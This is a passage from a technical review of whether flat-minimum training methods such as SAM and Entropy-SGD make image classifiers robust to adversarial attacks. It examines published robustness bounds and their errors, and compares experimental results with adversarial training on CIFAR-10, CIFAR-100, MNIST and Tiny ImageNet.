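A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the output becomes

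W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

If the input stays fixed and the weights change by V instead, the output becomes

(W + V)x = Wx + Vx

The two outputs agree whenever Vx = Wδ. The smallest weight change that achieves this is

V = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

and its size is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. For example, a layer with weights (3, 1) turns the input (1, 2) into 3 + 2 = 5. Adding 0.1 to the first input value raises the output to 5.3. Adding (0.06, 0.12) to the weights does the same, since 3.06 + 2 × 1.12 = 5.3. If this input's loss stays low under every weight change of that size, about 0.13, it must also stay low under this input change.

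Zhang and colleagues use this duality to explain intuitively why SAM might make a network robust. For a linear layer in the middle of a network, they reason that if the later layers tolerate the extra term Vx, they should also tolerate Wδ.

One weakness is that the required V depends on the image and the attack. At a flat minimum, applying a single V to all the training images raises their average loss only a little, but the loss on one image can still rise a lot. With 50,000 training images, a rise of 5 on one image and none on the others raises the average by only 0.0001. An attacker needs to succeed only on the image being attacked, which is usually not a training image.

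Nonlinear layers cause a deeper problem. A middle layer of a network receives features, which are numbers that earlier layers compute from the pixels. Those earlier layers can turn a small pixel change into a large feature change, and the amount differs from image to image. Sometimes no weight change can imitate the result. For example, many image networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network outputs w · max(0, x − 1) and receives x = 1. The feature is zero, so the output is zero for every w, and the loss is flat in w. But if w = 1,000, raising x to 1.1 raises the output to 100.

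### From flat minima to small input gradients

The first layer of a network avoids this problem because it multiplies the pixels before any nonlinearity acts on them. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, build their argument on it. Let f be the network's output, W₁ the first layer's weights, and g the list of rates at which f changes with each output of the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to W₁ is gxᵀ, which has size ‖g‖‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the image is W₁ᵀg, which has size at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖. Therefore

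‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

If small changes to the first layer's weights, W₁, have little effect on the output, then small changes to the pixels also have little effect, provided that W₁ is not too large and the image is not close to all zeros.

To bring in flatness, Ma and Ying assume the squared-error loss ½(f − y)² and a network that fits every training example exactly. The Hessian for one example is ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f, with derivatives taken in the weights, and an exact fit removes the second term. The Hessian trace of the training loss is then the average squared size of ∇f over the training images, which gives

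average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × Hessian trace

So a flat minimum does limit how fast the output changes with the pixels, at least on average over the training images.

The toy network abx shows how strongly the bound depends on the factor ‖W₁‖². If a is the first layer and x = 1, the input gradient is ab, which equals 1 for every perfect fit. The bound on its square is 2 for a = b = 1, about 10,001 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, and about 1 for a = 0.1 and b = 10. Replacing the full trace with the first layer's share, b², makes the bound a² × b² = 1 for every perfect fit. That product is the first layer's relative sharpness, so Ma and Ying's argument also yields a version of the bound that rescaling does not affect.

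Ma and Ying argue that SGD rarely produces very unbalanced weights, because it roughly preserves the balance between neighbouring ReLU layers. In a fully connected network they trained on FashionMNIST, the norm of the first layer grew from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and then barely changed. In this network and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients. High learning rates and small batches produced both. The experiments compared gradients but did not include attacks.

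Ma and Ying also prove a bound on how much the output can change when the input is within a distance δ of a training image. They combine their inequality with a stability condition, which says that SGD can stay at a minimum only if the average squared gradient for each weight is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They also assume that the gradients do not grow too quickly near the minimum.

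The bound is very loose. In its basic form, one of the factors multiplying δ is √(4NM/η) + 1, where N is the number of training images, M the number of weights and η the learning rate. With 50,000 images, a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is about 1.4 million. Stronger stability assumptions can reduce it towards √(2B/η) + 1 for batches of B images, which is 21 when B = 20 at the same learning rate, although other factors in the bound also change. The theory also assumes that the network fits its training data exactly under squared error, whereas most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which never reaches zero with finite weights.

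### One robust feature and many weak ones

Zhang and colleagues also study a toy classification problem in which the effects of SAM and adversarial training can be calculated. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the n remaining features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number (no longer the learning rate).

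The first feature is robust because a small change cannot flip its sign. Each of the others is only weakly correlated with the correct label, so a small shift can cancel or reverse the correlation, although together they still carry a lot of information about the label.

The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The best solution gives all the weak features the same weight, so Zhang and colleagues set those weights to 1. They define the robust feature weight W_R as w₁ divided by the sum of the n weak features' weights, so W_R = w₁/n.

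When y = 1, the sum of the weak features is normal with mean nη and variance n. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

p · Φ((nη + w₁)/√n) + (1 − p) · Φ((nη − w₁)/√n)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Standard training looks for the w₁ that maximises this. Setting the derivative to zero and taking logarithms gives 2ηw₁ = ln(p/(1 − p)), so

W_R (standard) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

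In adversarial training, the attacker moves every weak feature by ε against the label. This lowers their mean from η to η − ε and changes nothing else in the calculation. As long as ε < η,

W_R (adversarial training) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(η − ε))

SAM leaves the features alone and changes w₁ by up to ε. It chooses the w₁ whose worst accuracy within that range is highest. Accuracy falls slightly faster when w₁ is too small than when it is too large, so the safest choice is a little above the standard one. Zhang and colleagues estimate the increase for small ε as

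W_R (SAM) ≈ W_R (standard) × (1 + 2ε²/3)

For p = 0.9, n = 100, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give these results:

| Training | Robust feature weight | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with weak features attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1099 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| Adversarial | 0.2197 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| SAM | 0.1100 | 93.0 | 87.8 |

Adversarial training doubles the robust feature weight. It raises accuracy under attack by 2.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.9 points. SAM increases the weight by about 0.17%, which improves accuracy under attack by about 0.01 points. For SAM to match adversarial training, 2ε²/3 would have to equal 1, so ε would have to be about 1.22, well outside the range where the approximation holds.

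Even 0.17% is too high, because the proof replaces a factor of e^(−w²/(2n)) with e^(−w²). With the correct factor, SAM's relative gain is ε²/(3n), or about 0.0008% in this example. Matching adversarial training would require an ε of about 18, which is larger than w₁ itself (about 11 after standard training). SAM still pushes the weight in the right direction, but the effect shrinks as the number of weak features grows.

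The two values of ε are not really comparable either, because ε is a change to a feature in adversarial training and a change to a weight in SAM. Multiplying all the weights by 0.01 leaves every prediction the same, but it reduces w₁ to about 0.11, so a change of 0.05 is nearly half of it. The corrected gain from SAM would then be about 8% instead of 0.0008%. The comparison therefore depends on setting the weak features' weights to 1.

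The model leaves out a good deal:

- The SAM calculation changes only w₁, whereas the real algorithm changes every weight.
- The attacker never touches x₁, although moving it by 0.05 against the label would shift the classifier's score by 0.05w₁.
- The calculation uses the true distribution of the data instead of a finite training set, so the classifier cannot overfit. Preventing overfitting was the original purpose of flat minima.
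- A linear classifier cannot learn new features.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply directly to networks with several layers, though they expect the insight to carry over. But the model gives little reason to expect a large effect, so it probably does not explain the much larger gains they measured in real networks.

### Relative sharpness in the last layer

Walter and colleagues try to cover a whole network by splitting it in two. The feature extractor φ contains every layer except the last, and the last layer multiplies the features φ(x) by a weight matrix w to produce a score for each class. They borrow an identity from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*:

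w(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (w + wA)φ(x)

For any matrix A, adding Aφ(x) to every image's features φ(x) has exactly the same effect as adding wA to the last layer's weights w.

Petzka and colleagues used the identity to study generalisation and derived a measure from it called relative flatness. They proved that at a minimum of the average loss, random feature changes of relative size δ raise the loss by about δ²/(2m) times this measure, where m is the number of features. They assumed that these changes do not alter the correct labels. This increase is an average over images and directions, whereas an attacker picks the worst direction for one image.

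Walter and colleagues use a simpler upper bound on the measure, the relative sharpness κ of the last layer (its squared weight norm times its Hessian trace). For the cross-entropy loss on a single image, κ has a closed form. The score for class j is

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢφᵢ

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pⱼ. The derivative of the loss with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ − 1 for the correct class and pⱼ for the others. Differentiating again gives pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) in both cases, which is why the trace does not depend on the correct label. Each weight wⱼᵢ affects the score in proportion to φᵢ, so the second derivative with respect to that weight is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)φᵢ². Adding these up over all the weights gives the trace, and multiplying by ‖w‖² gives

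κ = ‖w‖² × ‖φ(x)‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The factors of κ are the size of the weights, the size of the features and the network's uncertainty. With ten equally likely classes, the uncertainty is 0.9. If the network puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02, so κ is 45 times smaller for the same weights and features. Multiplying the weights w by a large constant makes the network more confident without changing its decisions. For any image with a clear winning class, increasing this constant eventually drives κ towards zero, because the squared norm of w grows quadratically while the uncertainty shrinks exponentially.

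Walter and colleagues justify looking only at the last layer by tracing curvature backwards through the network. Linear layers and ReLUs add no curvature, so the curvature in each earlier layer comes from the output. If it vanishes at the output, it also vanishes in every earlier layer's own Hessian. They note that this does not hold for transformers, because attention layers can add curvature.

### A bound on the rise in loss

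The bound applies to an attack that moves an image x to a new image ξ at an ℓ2 distance of at most δ. Walter and colleagues derive it in five steps:

1. Assume that φ is L-Lipschitz, which means that the features never move more than L times as far as the image. They then move by at most Lδ.
2. Assume that the features of x have length at least r. The relative change in the features, Δ, is then at most Lδ/r.
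3. Write the new features as φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), where A only rotates or reflects, and use the identity to turn this into a weight change ΔwA.
4. Expand the loss in the last layer's weights. The rise consists of a first-order term, a curvature term of at most ½Δ²κ, and a remainder.
5. Drop the first-order term, on the grounds that the slope is zero at a minimum.

For k classes and m features, and with images scaled to length at most 1, the result is

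loss at ξ − loss at x ≤ (L²δ² / 2r²) · κ + (δ³ / 24r³) · kmL⁶

The assumption about r rules out cases like the ReLU example, where the feature was zero and no weight change could have the same effect as the attack. If the loss stays below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network assigns the correct class a probability above one half, so it still predicts that class.

When the curvature term dominates, a rise of at most τ is guaranteed for distances up to about (r/L)√(2τ/κ). Cutting κ to a quarter therefore doubles the guaranteed distance. (Walter and colleagues give a cube root instead of a square root, but they mix up two coefficients when solving the cubic equation.)

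The bound depends heavily on the Lipschitz assumption. L covers every layer before the last, including all the nonlinear processing that made the simple argument fail. A flat last layer places no limit on L. Even if κ were zero, the remainder would limit the guaranteed distance to (r/L²)(24τ/(km))^(1/3). With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and a tolerated rise of 0.1, that distance is about 0.08 for L = 1 but 0.0008 for L = 10. Walter and colleagues note that L is large for most realistic networks and that they do not intend the bound as a tight guarantee in practice.

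The guarantee is also local, because κ describes the curvature at the original image and changes as the image and the network's probabilities change. Near a boundary between two classes, each class has a probability of about one half and the uncertainty factor is about 0.5. Further on, the network may become confident in the wrong class, and κ falls close to zero again. Walter and colleagues saw this when they followed attacks step by step. A low κ at an image does not show how far away the boundary is, so they conclude that flatness implies local but not global robustness.

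### The missing first-order term

In September 2026, Opazo showed that the bound fails even locally. The mistake is in the fifth step. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients for the training images average to zero, but individual gradients can be nonzero and cancel out. For a single image with nonzero features, cross-entropy has no minimum at any finite weights, because the loss can always fall further if the network becomes more confident.

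The omission matters most for small perturbations. If the loss has a slope of size s at an image, moving the features a short distance t uphill raises the loss by about st. The published bound contains only t² and t³ terms, which shrink faster than st as t approaches zero, so below some distance the actual rise must exceed the bound.

Opazo's counterexample has two classes, one feature x and three training examples, all with x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, for instance with a weight of 0 for label 0 and ln 2 for label 1. If d is the weight for label 1 minus the weight for label 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to d is −1/3 for each example with label 1 and 2/3 for the example with label 0. The three gradients sum to zero, although none of them is zero.

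For an example with label 1, changing x from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the published bound of 0.000011. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the bound certifies every change up to 0.0299. The change of 0.01 is well inside that range, but it raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

This refutes the guarantee, but the perturbation does not produce an adversarial example, as label 1 still has a probability of about 0.665. The counterexample is also unusual because identical inputs have conflicting labels, so no classifier can fit them all. A network that fits its training data well has much smaller gradients for individual images, but its curvature is smaller too. If a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability q, the loss has a slope of q and a curvature of q(1 − q) in the score difference. Both are nearly proportional to q when q is small, so training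 to higher confidence doesn't make the first-order term negligible beside the curvature term.

### The repaired bound

Opazo's repaired bound keeps the first-order term. If d is the change in the features, then

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D²/8) · ‖d‖²

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The last layer's weight matrix has one row per class, and D is the largest distance between any two rows.

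The second term comes from bounding the curvature of the loss, which in any direction equals the variance of the rows' components in that direction, with each class weighted by its probability. A quantity that stays within a range of width D has a variance of at most D²/4, and the factor of ½ in the second-order term reduces this to D²/8. The variance limit applies at every point along the path, so the bound has no remainder term. The bound also holds for perturbations of any size and does not require the weights to be at a minimum.

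In the three-example case, D is about 0.693 and ‖g‖ is about 0.231. The repaired bound allows a rise of 0.0023165, and the actual rise is 0.0023158. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the bound certifies a distance of about 0.0004, roughly 1/70 of the false radius.

The corrected theorem covers only changes to the features. A guarantee for pixels still requires dividing the certified distance by L, and a useful value of L is hard to establish for a deep network. The formula also no longer contains relative sharpness, since D depends only on the last layer's weights and g is a slope. The guarantee is therefore not based on flatness, although high confidence in the correct class does make g small.

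Opazo tested both expressions on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with the same 2,048 test images for each. The test moved the features of each image in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by a set fraction of their length. It compared the actual rise with the curvature term ½Δ²κ from the original bound, without the remainder, and with the repaired bound:

| Change in features, as a fraction of their length | Cases where the loss rose by more than the curvature term (%) | Median size of the first-order term relative to the curvature term | Median ratio of repaired bound to actual rise |
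|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100.00 | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100.00 | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100.00 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100.00 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.34 | 1.06 | 38.0 |

The repaired bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It is nearly exact for tiny changes but far too cautious for larger ones. When Opazo used the curvature term alone to certify that the loss would rise by at most 0.1, the loss could rise by more than that within the certified distance in 24.43% of cases, so the problem also occurs outside the artificial example. The test did not attack images, and changing pixels may not be able to produce some of these feature changes.

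### Rewriting the weights without changing the network

Opazo's other objection is that κ can change when the network's predictions do not. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix changes all the scores for an image by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities stay the same. The curvature factors in κ also stay the same, but ‖w‖² changes. In the three-example case, the weights (0, ln 2) and (10, 10 + ln 2) define the same classifier, but κ is about 446 times larger for the second pair.

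Subtracting the average row from every row removes this ambiguity and gives the smallest κ of any equivalent version. A common alternative, setting one class's row to zero, gives exactly twice the centred κ when averaged over the choice of class. Ordinary training keeps κ closer to its centred value. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, κ started 10% to 12% above that value, and weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights) pulled it closer. For normally trained networks, this ambiguity is a much smaller problem than the missing first-order term.

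This matters more if κ becomes part of the training objective. Opazo took pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifted the rows of one network in each pair to make its κ 100 times larger, and then gave both a single matched update. In all five pairs of fully trained ResNets, some predicted probabilities then differed by at least 0.99. With the centred measure, the differences stayed at the level of rounding error. The shift was deliberately large, but the result shows that lowering or raising κ can affect two copies of the same classifier differently.

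Objections of this kind go back to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). The toy network's rescaling also works for ReLU layers, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights by c and divide the next layer's by c without changing the network's output. This divides the second derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights by c² and multiplies those with respect to the next layer's weights by c². Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, we can choose c to make the largest Hessian eigenvalue as large as we like.

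Measuring flatness by volume works no better. Dinh and colleagues considered the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a fixed tolerance, which is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original idea. Rescaling produces infinitely many equivalent sets of weights, and this region has infinite volume for every minimum, so all minima are equally flat by this measure.

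Relative sharpness solves the problem that Dinh and colleagues identified. If rescaling multiplies the features by c and divides the last layer's weights by c, the two changes cancel in κ. They do not fully cancel in Walter and colleagues' bound. L and r both grow by a factor of c, so the curvature term stays the same, but the remainder contains L⁶/r³ and grows by a factor of c³. The repaired bound passes both this test and the row-shifting one. When L is used to convert it into a bound for images, the changes in g and D cancel the change in L.

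The rescaling argument shows that a robust network can have a high Hessian trace, but it does not show that a fragile network can have a low one. Ma and Ying point out, for generalisation, that flatness may be sufficient without being necessary. In the toy network abx at x = 1, the trace a² + b² is at least 2ab for positive weights, and ab is the input gradient. A trace of 2 therefore guarantees an input gradient of at most 1, whereas a trace of 100 allows any value up to 50.

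## Experiments comparing flat-minimum training with adversarial training

Mathematical bounds on the effect of flatness are too loose to predict how well a real network resists attacks, so researchers measure it in experiments. They train one network with an ordinary method and another with a flat-minimum method, both on unmodified data, then attack both and compare them with an adversarially trained network. On images, flat-minimum networks have usually resisted attacks better than ordinary ones but much worse than adversarially trained ones. Their clearest gains over ordinary networks are at perturbation budgets far below the usual 8/255.

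### Batch size and curvature

Before SAM, changing the batch size was an easy way to reach a flatter or sharper minimum. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 2,048 images. They continued each run until the training loss was 0.001 or less, then computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and attacked the test images with one-step FGSM at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 (about 2.6/255 and 5.1/255).

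| Batch size | Largest Hessian eigenvalue, training loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.01 (%) | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.02 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68 | 42.70 | 30.38 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32 | 44.76 | 32.59 |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.54 | 34.94 | 19.99 |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.25 | 25.08 | 12.94 |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.31 | 16.31 | 3.77 |

From batches of 64 to batches of 2,048, the eigenvalue grew about a hundredfold and accuracy under the larger attack fell from 32.6% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy did not change. The trend was the same for a second CIFAR-10 network and for a residual network on CIFAR-100. (The published CIFAR-100 results for batches of 256 and 512 are identical in most columns, which looks like a copying error.)

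These accuracies are probably much too high, because FGSM is a weak attack. Yao and colleagues saw no difference with a ten-step version of FGSM. However, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) reports that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was only 8.9% accurate under ten-step PGD at 2/255, a smaller budget than either of these.

The results also don't fit the idea that flat minima make networks robust by reducing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. When the batch size rose from 16 to 512, accuracy under FGSM at 0.02 fell by more than half, but the size of the gradient on the test images also fell by about half, from 20.4 to 10.4. On the training images, which the networks classified perfectly, it stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 at every batch size. The gradient at the original image was therefore a poor predictor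 of how the networks behaved once the attack had changed the image.

In the workshop paper *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) repeated the experiment with four networks and three datasets. Under Yao and colleagues' training settings, they found the same decline in accuracy under FGSM, although their figures differed. They then raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, using 0.01 for a batch of 64 and 0.02 for a batch of 128. Clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and PGD, and the largest eigenvalue then all stayed roughly constant across batch sizes. The decline therefore comes from the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the strength of the noise in SGD, and not from large batches as such.

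They also found a counterexample on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. When one network was trained at a fixed learning rate, both its curvature and its accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3 rose as the batch size grew. The largest eigenvalue alone therefore doesn't determine which of two networks is more robust, though a measure of flatness that rescaling does not affect might still track robustness here.

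Even where low curvature and robustness occur together, flatness may not be the cause. Yao and colleagues found that adversarial training also keeps the weights in regions of low curvature, so whatever makes a network robust might also make it flatter. Later evidence is mixed. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports that networks trained on FGSM examples were sharper than ordinary ones by two of three measures on CIFAR-10 and by all three on CIFAR-100.

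### Entropy-SGD

Entropy-SGD explicitly seeks flat minima, so it gives a more direct test than varying the batch size does. In *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the MNIST digits with SGD and with Entropy-SGD, using five exploratory steps per update and a scope γ of 0.001. Clean accuracy was 99.39% with SGD and 99.24% with Entropy-SGD. Under a 20-step PGD attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to 0.97% with SGD and 1.17% with Entropy-SGD, a difference of about 20 images out of 10,000. An adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 99.36% and an accuracy of 96.01% under attack.

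The other attacks gave similar results. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest input change that alters the predicted label, accuracy was 32.37% with SGD, 34.34% with Entropy-SGD and 94.25% with adversarial training. In a separate test with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 40 PGD steps, Entropy-SGD did slightly worse than SGD (19.12% against 19.40%), while adversarial training reached 72.94%.

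Jagatap and colleagues conclude that networks trained to find flat minima are no more robust than those trained with ordinary SGD. They attribute this to Entropy-SGD protecting against changes to the weights, which does not necessarily help against changes to the data. They then applied the same averaging idea to the images instead of the weights. The result is clear for these networks, but an attack budget of 0.3 is so large that it would hide a small gain, and other values of γ might produce flatter minima.

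Khritankov and colleagues' poster on wide minima reports 89% to 96% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM. Jagatap and colleagues' SGD network had less than 1% accuracy under PGD at the same perturbation budget. The networks and training settings differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the poster's result may be due to FGSM being the weaker attack.

### SAM on small photographs

The best evidence for flat minima as a defence comes from SAM. Wei and colleagues reported the first results in a 2023 workshop paper, and Zhang and colleagues extended them in 2024 to more attacks, networks and tasks.

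The main experiments use PreActResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes through the data with SGD, Adam or SAM, and varied SAM's radius ρ from 0.1 to 0.4. They trained two more networks adversarially, one at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and one at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.5 points.

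All the networks then faced the same attacks at small budgets. FGSM and ten-step PGD used an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, while a second PGD attack and AutoAttack used an ℓ2 budget of 32/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD, ℓ∞ 1/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
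| Adam | 93.9 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 76.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| SGD | 94.5 | 37.9 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 46.2 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 78.8 | 22.9 | 20.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.4 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 29.5 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 56.6 | 57.5 |

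Although SAM does not train on attacked images, with ρ = 0.4 it more than doubled SGD's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, from 11.4% to 25.4%, and raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points. Adversarial training at the ℓ2 budget reached 57.5% under AutoAttack but lost 12.3 points of clean accuracy. SAM closed about 30% of the gap in AutoAttack accuracy between SGD and adversarial training, and about 38% of the gap on CIFAR-10.

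Zhang and colleagues introduce their results by comparing SAM with Adam on CIFAR-100, where the score rises from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. The improvement would look smaller against SGD, which is the fairer baseline because it is considerably more robust than Adam. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, SGD scored 17.8 points higher than Adam, and SAM scored 20.1 points higher than SGD.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger images, the pattern was similar but the scores were lower. SGD had 57.4% clean accuracy and 2.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, SAM with ρ = 0.4 had 57.9% and 10.3%, and ℓ2 adversarial training had 41.6% and 32.8%. SAM's robust accuracy was about four times SGD's, but the SAM-trained network still misclassified almost nine in ten attacked images.

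Two other attacks don't limit the size of the change to each pixel. StAdv bends the image slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against it was 35.2% for SGD, 54.9% for SAM (ρ = 0.4) and 82.0% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. Pixle rearranges pixels, and every network did poorly against it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy against Pixle was 8.1% for SAM (ρ = 0.5), 7.3% for ℓ∞ adversarial training and 10.5% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Adversarial training loses much of its advantage against Pixle because the attack is unlike those used in training.

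### The effect of radius, variant and network

SAM also has a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy peaked at 95.5% with a radius of ρ = 0.2. Raising ρ to 0.5 further increased accuracy under AutoAttack to 58.4%, the highest of any SAM network, but lowered clean accuracy to 94.5%, the same as SGD's. At its default radius of 0.05, SAM will probably provide less robustness than these experiments found at larger radii.

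Zhang and colleagues' paper gives two different accuracies under AutoAttack for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another, although the clean and StAdv results are the same in both. The lower number is almost certainly correct. At the same ℓ2 budget, this network scored 53.5% under ten-step PGD and 53.8% under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four components, and the full AutoAttack should not leave more images correctly classified than these weaker attacks.

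The two papers also report different results for SGD, and the difference is unexplained. Under ten-step PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, Wei and colleagues' SGD network scored 51.7% on CIFAR-10 and Zhang and colleagues' scored 41.5%. Both used the same architecture and training schedule, so the attack settings may account for the difference. SAM beat SGD in both papers, by 12.7 and 17.1 points respectively.

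The variants of SAM did not all improve robustness equally:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, ℓ2 32/255 (%) | StAdv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 35.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
| ESAM, ρ = 0.5 | 94.4 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| ASAM, ρ = 0.5 | 95.7 | 44.2 | 36.6 |

ESAM, a version of SAM that needs less computation, kept most of SAM's gain. ASAM, which scales each weight's perturbation to the size of the weight, had the best clean accuracy and the smallest gain in robustness. This suggests that the same kind of flatness does not improve both. However, ASAM's radius is not comparable with SAM's, and ASAM might be more robust with a larger one.

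The gains also depend on the network. With ρ = 0.1, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points on PreActResNet-18, but by only 2.4 points on the much larger WideResNet-28-10 (from 39.6% to 42.0%) and 2.9 points on DeiT, a vision transformer (from 21.3% to 24.2%). DeiT reached only about 69% clean accuracy, so it is a poor test of transformers. The small gain on WideResNet is more worrying for SAM as a defence, because adversarial training benefits from larger networks. A larger ρ might improve the WideResNet result, as it did on the smaller network.

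These experiments compare training methods without varying flatness on its own, so they can't prove that flatness caused the gain in robustness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a greater reliance on robust features.

### What happens at larger budgets

Redgrave and Czajka note that most ℓ∞ tests use a single perturbation budget, typically 8/255. Zhang and colleagues tested their image classifiers only up to 1/255. Wei and colleagues tested up to 2/255, where SAM's advantage over ordinary training was considerably smaller than at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, SAM with ρ = 0.4 had an accuracy under PGD of 56.1% at 1/255 and 15.6% at 2/255, compared with 39.6% and 8.9% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy fell from 28.3% to 6.5%.

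Neither paper gives SAM's accuracy at 8/255, but these results set an upper limit on it. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can use any perturbation allowed at 2/255, so the same networks can't have a true robust accuracy above 15.6% on CIFAR-10 or 6.5% on CIFAR-100 at the larger budget. The real figures are probably close to zero, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 40 points when the budget doubled from 1/255 to 2/255, and 8/255 is four times as large as 2/255.

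Adversarial training does far better than SAM at that budget. Jagatap and colleagues list results for a large WideResNet under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Basic adversarial training scored 47.0%, or 56.8% with early stopping. Two variants, TRADES and MART, scored 56.6% and 57.4%, with clean accuracies of 84.9% and 84.2%. These results date from 2020 or earlier, and PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, but all four scores under attack are at least three times SAM's upper limit.

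Experiments with data augmentation also suggest that flatness gives little protection against attacks at 8/255. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* reports results for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with AugMix or PixMix, which alter and blend the training images without using attacks. Both produced flatter minima, with the average loss under random weight noise falling from 1.01 with ordinary training to 0.52 with AugMix and 0.37 with PixMix. But under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, the flatter networks kept only about 0.4% and 0.5% accuracy, slightly less than the ordinary network's 1.5%.

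The same networks did better under an ℓ2 attack with a nominal budget of 0.5. Accuracy was 22.3% with ordinary training, 29.3% with AugMix and 34.8% with PixMix. The attack took 20 steps of length 0.0125, which can cover at most 0.25, so it may have used only half its budget. Augmentation also changes what the network learns from the data, and it raised clean accuracy by more than five points, so flatness may not explain the higher accuracy under attack.

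How promising flat-minimum training looks therefore depends on the attack budget. Changes of 1/255 are worth resisting because people rarely notice them, but a SAM network has little protection against changes two or three times as large.

### Adversarial training at the same small budgets

Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM can replace adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more than robustness. Their main comparison favours SAM on accuracy because the adversarially trained networks were trained against much larger attacks than the test used. Training at 8/255 lowers a network's accuracy but makes it more resistant to large perturbations, which a test at 1/255 doesn't include.

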